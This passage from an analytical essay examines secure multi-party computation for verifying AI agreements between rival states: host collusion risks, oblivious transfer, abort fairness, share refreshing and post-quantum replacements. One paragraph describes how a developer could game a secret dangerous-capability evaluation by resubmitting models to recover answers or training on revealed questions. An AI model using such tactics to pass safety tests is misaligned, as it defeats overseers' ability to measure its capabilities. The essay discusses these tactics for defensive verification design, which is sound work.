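Even if every developer entered true figures, someone would have to run the protocol. Rival companies in one country can probably find hosts. Each company could split its figures into secret shares and give one to a university, one to an audit firm and one to a government institute, and the companies could sue any host that broke its contract. The United States and China have few institutions that both trust, and no court that could punish either of them. They could still look for neutral hosts, or run a two-party protocol in which each state relies only on its own computer.

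### Neutral hosts or none

With three hosts and Shamir's scheme, any two hosts can recover the data. Suppose a spy agency has a 20% chance of getting into any one host, independently of the others. Its chance of getting into at least two is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104,

or about 10%.

The data would be less secure if each state ran one of the three hosts itself and a neutral country ran the third, even though each state might feel safer. The United States would need to compromise only the neutral host to read China's data, so its chance would be 20%, and China would have the same chance against American data. With five hosts, three of them neutral, and three shares needed to recover the data, each rival would have to compromise two of the neutral hosts, and the chance falls back to 10%. The real risk may be higher, because hosts that use the same chips and software can fall to the same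 attack.

A two-party protocol needs no hosts. Each state's data stay hidden as long as its own computer and the cryptography are secure. However, Archer and colleagues estimate that such a protocol usually runs at least ten times slower than one with three semi-honest hosts.

Much of the extra work goes into oblivious transfer, a procedure in which a sender offers two messages and a receiver reads one of them. The sender does not learn which one, and the receiver learns nothing about the other. This is enough to multiply two hidden bits. Suppose the United States and China each hold a 1. The United States picks a random bit, here 1, and offers two messages. The first is the random bit, and the second is the random bit plus its own bit, which is 1 + 1 = 0 modulo 2. China takes the first message if its bit is 0 and the second if its bit is 1, so it receives 0. The United States keeps its random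 1. These two results are shares of the product because they add up to 1.

According to *Secure Multi-Party Biometric Verification using QKD assisted Quantum Oblivious Transfer* (2025), garbled circuits need one oblivious transfer for each input bit, and protocols that compute on shared bits need one for each multiplication. Comparing two 64-bit numbers takes roughly a hundred multiplications, so two states could easily check a computing limit this way. But a private test of a language model already takes weeks with weaker security, and a tenfold slowdown would rule it out.

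### Stopping after the answer

In a two-party protocol, neither side can be sure of getting the result. Both sides start without the answer and learn it through messages sent one at a time, so at some point one side must know more about it than the other. That side can then stop sending messages.

Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no protocol can solve this problem in general without an honest majority. His proof concerns a joint coin toss, which two states might use to choose a data centre for inspection. *Secure Multiparty Computation with Partial Fairness* (2010) explains that a toss that takes *r* rounds of messages can be no more than 1/*r*-secure, so with 100 rounds, a side that stops at the right moment can shift the odds by about one percentage point.

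Adding rounds makes it less useful for one side to stop early. In one approach, the two sides receive an answer in each of 1,000 rounds. The answers are dummies until a secretly chosen round and correct from then on. A cheating side gains only by stopping at exactly that round, which it cannot recognise, so its chance of gaining is well under 1%. If a message and its reply take a fifth of a second, the exchange takes a little over three minutes. This works for a yes or no answer, but not when both the inputs and the answer can take an enormous number of values. Some two-party functions allow complete fairness.

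A weaker guarantee is that the honest side notices when the other stops. This is typically much easier to achieve, according to *An Almost-Optimally Fair Three-Party Coin-Flipping Protocol* (2021), and for coin tosses it is possible against any number of corrupt parties. For more than two parties, *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (2021) describes protocols that identify which one stopped, so that the others can exclude it and start again.

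An agreement's rules can remove much of the gain from stopping a computation early. If the inspected state abandons the coin toss, the inspectors could choose the data centre themselves. If either state abandons a check of the computing limit, the other could treat that as a violation, after allowing for a few network failures. Stopping is more tempting when the result itself is valuable. For example, if two states add up their computing power, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's, so the first to see the total could stop before the other sees it.

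A neutral referee could prevent this. The protocol would split the result into two shares, one for each state, and both states would deposit their shares with the referee before exchanging them. If one then refused to hand over its share, the referee would release it. If a state refused to deposit its share, the protocol would stop before anyone had learned anything. The referee could learn the result but not the inputs, so the states would need to trust it with far less than they would a host.

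### What restrains an operator

In the civilian projects, operators had something to lose. The Boston council feared lawsuits and needed employers to take part again, and the Estonian hosts had signed contracts. Similarly, Faisal and colleagues say that when companies use MPC internally, legal agreements discourage employees from departing from the protocol.

These restraints are much weaker between states. A host must obey the laws of the country it operates in, and that country's intelligence service may be able to demand the shares it holds and forbid it to tell anyone. A contract with a foreign government would do little to prevent this. Reputation is a weak restraint when collusion may leave no trace. States also have more to gain from colluding. A state might sacrifice all future rounds to learn how far ahead its rival is, whereas a university is unlikely to sacrifice its reputation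 to see a payroll.

The Estonian hosts deleted their shares on an agreed date, but a rival state could keep a copy and wait for a chance to obtain the rest. Hosts can make old shares useless to a thief by refreshing them. For example, suppose the number 42 is split modulo 100 into 17, 58 and 67. The hosts create random shares of zero, such as 20, 30 and 50, and add one to each original share. This gives 37, 88 and 17, which still add up to 42. A spy who copied the first host's share before the refresh and the other two afterwards would have 17, 88 and 17, which add up to 22. Refreshing does not stop hosts that collude, because they can all keep their shares from the same day.

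### Tests that the developer may not see

The rivals have to agree on what to compute, whoever runs the protocol. Estonia's tax analysts did not want to show their rules to the other hosts, and an AI verifier has a similar reason to hide its tests, since a developer could train its model on them. But a developer that lets a secret program run on its model cannot know what the program is meant to find.

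Private function evaluation makes the program a secret input. The parties run a fixed public program that can carry out any other program up to a given size, so the developer learns only the secret program's maximum size. This makes the computation tens of times larger for a program of a million logic gates.

The developer can limit the damage by restricting the length of the answer. A yes or no reveals at most one bit, while a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contains 128 billion bits, so the verifier could not steal the weights this way. But the verifier could still ask an improper question without the developer ever knowing. One bit is enough to reveal whether the model has a certain confidential design feature, and a 10,000-bit answer could contain 1,250 characters of a secret document stored with the model.

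A compromise that needs less computation is to hide only the questions. Both sides agree on a public program that puts each question to the model, marks the answers and reports the score. The verifier commits to its questions before it learns anything about the model, so it can't tailor them later. To show that the questions are reasonable, the verifier could commit to 2,000, let the developer choose 1,000 at random to read, and use the rest for the test. If 20 of the 2,000 were improper, the developer would have about a one in a million chance of seeing none of them, but if only one were improper, the developer would miss it half the time.

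The developer can train on the questions it has read, so each test uses up twice as many as it needs. Questions about weapons may be too dangerous to show to anyone without a security clearance. The commitment shows only that the questions did not change, and the two sides could still disagree about whether a high score means a model is dangerous.

Repeated tests leak information in both directions. A developer that could resubmit its model freely might change the model's answer to one multiple-choice question at a time and watch the score. With four options per question, it could recover the answers to 1,000 questions in about 3,000 runs. SecureDNA limits queries to its secret list for a similar reason. Reporting only a pass or a fail would slow the developer down, and a cap on runs would stop it, provided it could not submit more models through affiliated companies. But developers update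 their models often, so a strict cap would leave many versions untested.

### Whose software

The Danish researchers wrote the program that ran on all three of the auction's laptops, and Cybernetica compiled the software for every host in the Estonian students study. The United States and China would be very unlikely to run software that the other had written or compiled alone. They could review the source code together, compile it separately and compare fingerprints of the compiled programs. This would show that both were running the code they had reviewed, but the code might still be unsafe, because a reviewer who found a flaw could keep quiet and use it later.

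Alternatively, each state could write its own program from a shared specification. In a two-party protocol, a back door in the American program would not expose Chinese data, because that program would run only on American machines and receive only the messages the protocol allows. Three hosts could also use different programs, so that one flaw would not compromise all three. This takes more engineering, and when two programs disagree, the programmers cannot compare the secret data to find out why, so they would need to do most of their testing beforehand on invented data. Separate programs also give no protection if the specification is wrong or the mathematics behind it fails.

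### Weaknesses in the mathematics

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, but they named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had previously planned. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* had described other attacks in July, but those had not affected any systems in use.

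The best public clues about which algorithms are affected come from an advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued on 2 December, urging operators of national security systems to switch faster. It asked them to look for several kinds of cryptography, including most elliptic curves other than two large ones. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptographer Valsorda concludes that the widely used 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst is less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), because earlier NSA guidance had already specified the larger curve P-384 and long RSA keys. The advisory still accepts RSA, an older method that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), Steven Bellovin takes this as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring.

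If Valsorda is right, some parts of an MPC system would be in trouble and others would not.

| Part | What an attacker must overcome | If 256-bit curves fail |
|---|---|---|
| Shares held by hosts | Missing shares | No effect |
| Shares sent to hosts | Public-key encryption, often with curves | Recorded shares become readable |
| Oblivious transfer | Public-key methods, often with curves | One side may read what the other hid |
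| Blinded lists | Curves | Outsiders can test guesses against the list |
| Signed reports from chips and enclaves | Signatures, often with curves | An ordinary computer could pass for a protected one |
| Homomorphic encryption | Structured lattices | No effect |

Secret sharing does not depend on any problem being hard to solve, but the shares have to be encrypted on their way to the hosts. An eavesdropper who recorded the encrypted shares 17, 58 and 67 could add them up as soon as the encryption failed. How much this matters depends on how long the data stay sensitive. Bellovin says the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more. The size of last year's training run would stop being sensitive much sooner, though a model's weights or the location of a hidden data centre might not.

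Breaking the private matching in Google's 2019 password check would expose Google's records to guessing, but the user's login would stay hidden from Google. The check used a 224-bit curve, which should be easier to attack than a 256-bit one. In the small example given earlier, a user whose login hashes to 4 ends up with 12 after removing their own blinding. If they could work out that 4 to the power 5 leaves 12, they would know that Google's secret power is 5 and could test guesses against its records without asking Google.

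#### Post-quantum replacements

Two rivals without a host must still rely on a hard problem, because oblivious transfer between two ordinary computers depends on one. However, they can replace the vulnerable part with fairly little effort, because only a small number of initial transfers need a new method. *A Survey on Quantum-Safe Cryptographic Mechanisms* (2026) explains that protocols can stretch these into a very large number using only fast private-key operations.

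The survey's main examples of post-quantum transfers and homomorphic encryption rely on structured lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and the cryptography depends on problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. Structured lattices have extra algebraic patterns that make the software more efficient (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

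Those patterns may also help attackers. In November 2026, Anthropic shared with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) a quantum algorithm that exploits these patterns. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of NIST's standards, so it is not a practical threat. The joint statement says the newly announced weaknesses are unrelated to this result.

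The lattice result may matter more for MPC than for ordinary encryption, because the attack's theoretical speedup grows with a number called the ring degree. NIST's main standards fix this number at 256, while homomorphic encryption commonly uses degrees in the thousands. CIRG did not estimate how hard homomorphic encryption would be to attack, but it expects the attack to improve soon. It recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and making each easy to replace. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, found the NSA's urgency surprising because all the post-quantum algorithms are relatively new.

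Other forms of oblivious transfer avoid lattices. *Oblivis* (2026) describes one that doesn't rely on any hard mathematical problem, but it adds a third server and assumes that everyone follows the protocol. Quantum oblivious transfer sends particles of light between the two sides and needs only weaker assumptions, like those behind hash functions. *Performance of Practical Quantum Oblivious Key Distribution* (2025) argues that researchers understand better how hard it is to break such private-key methods than to break those based on elliptic curves or lattices.

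*Improving Quantum Oblivious Transfer using Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) reports no more than a few quantum transfers an hour. A protocol might start with 128 transfers and extend them into millions. At three an hour, those 128 would take almost two days. That would be too slow for matching share trades but tolerable for a yearly declaration, if the two states could build a quantum link between them.

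#### When one side knows more mathematics

The December discoveries also give rivals a new reason to distrust a two-party protocol. The US government knows about weaknesses that the companies have not published, so China could not rule out that an American negotiator was proposing cryptography that the US could break. A verifier would have the same worry about a developer whose unreleased models are better at mathematics than anything the verifier has. Nobody has shown that a company or a state has used the weaknesses to do this, and Anthropic and OpenAI point out that other laboratories could make similar discoveries.

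A state with this worry might prefer secret sharing among neutral hosts, despite the risk of collusion. It could also avoid public-key encryption when sending messages to the hosts. Couriers would deliver disks of random numbers in advance, and the state would use each number once to mask a message. One disk would hold enough numbers for years of declarations.
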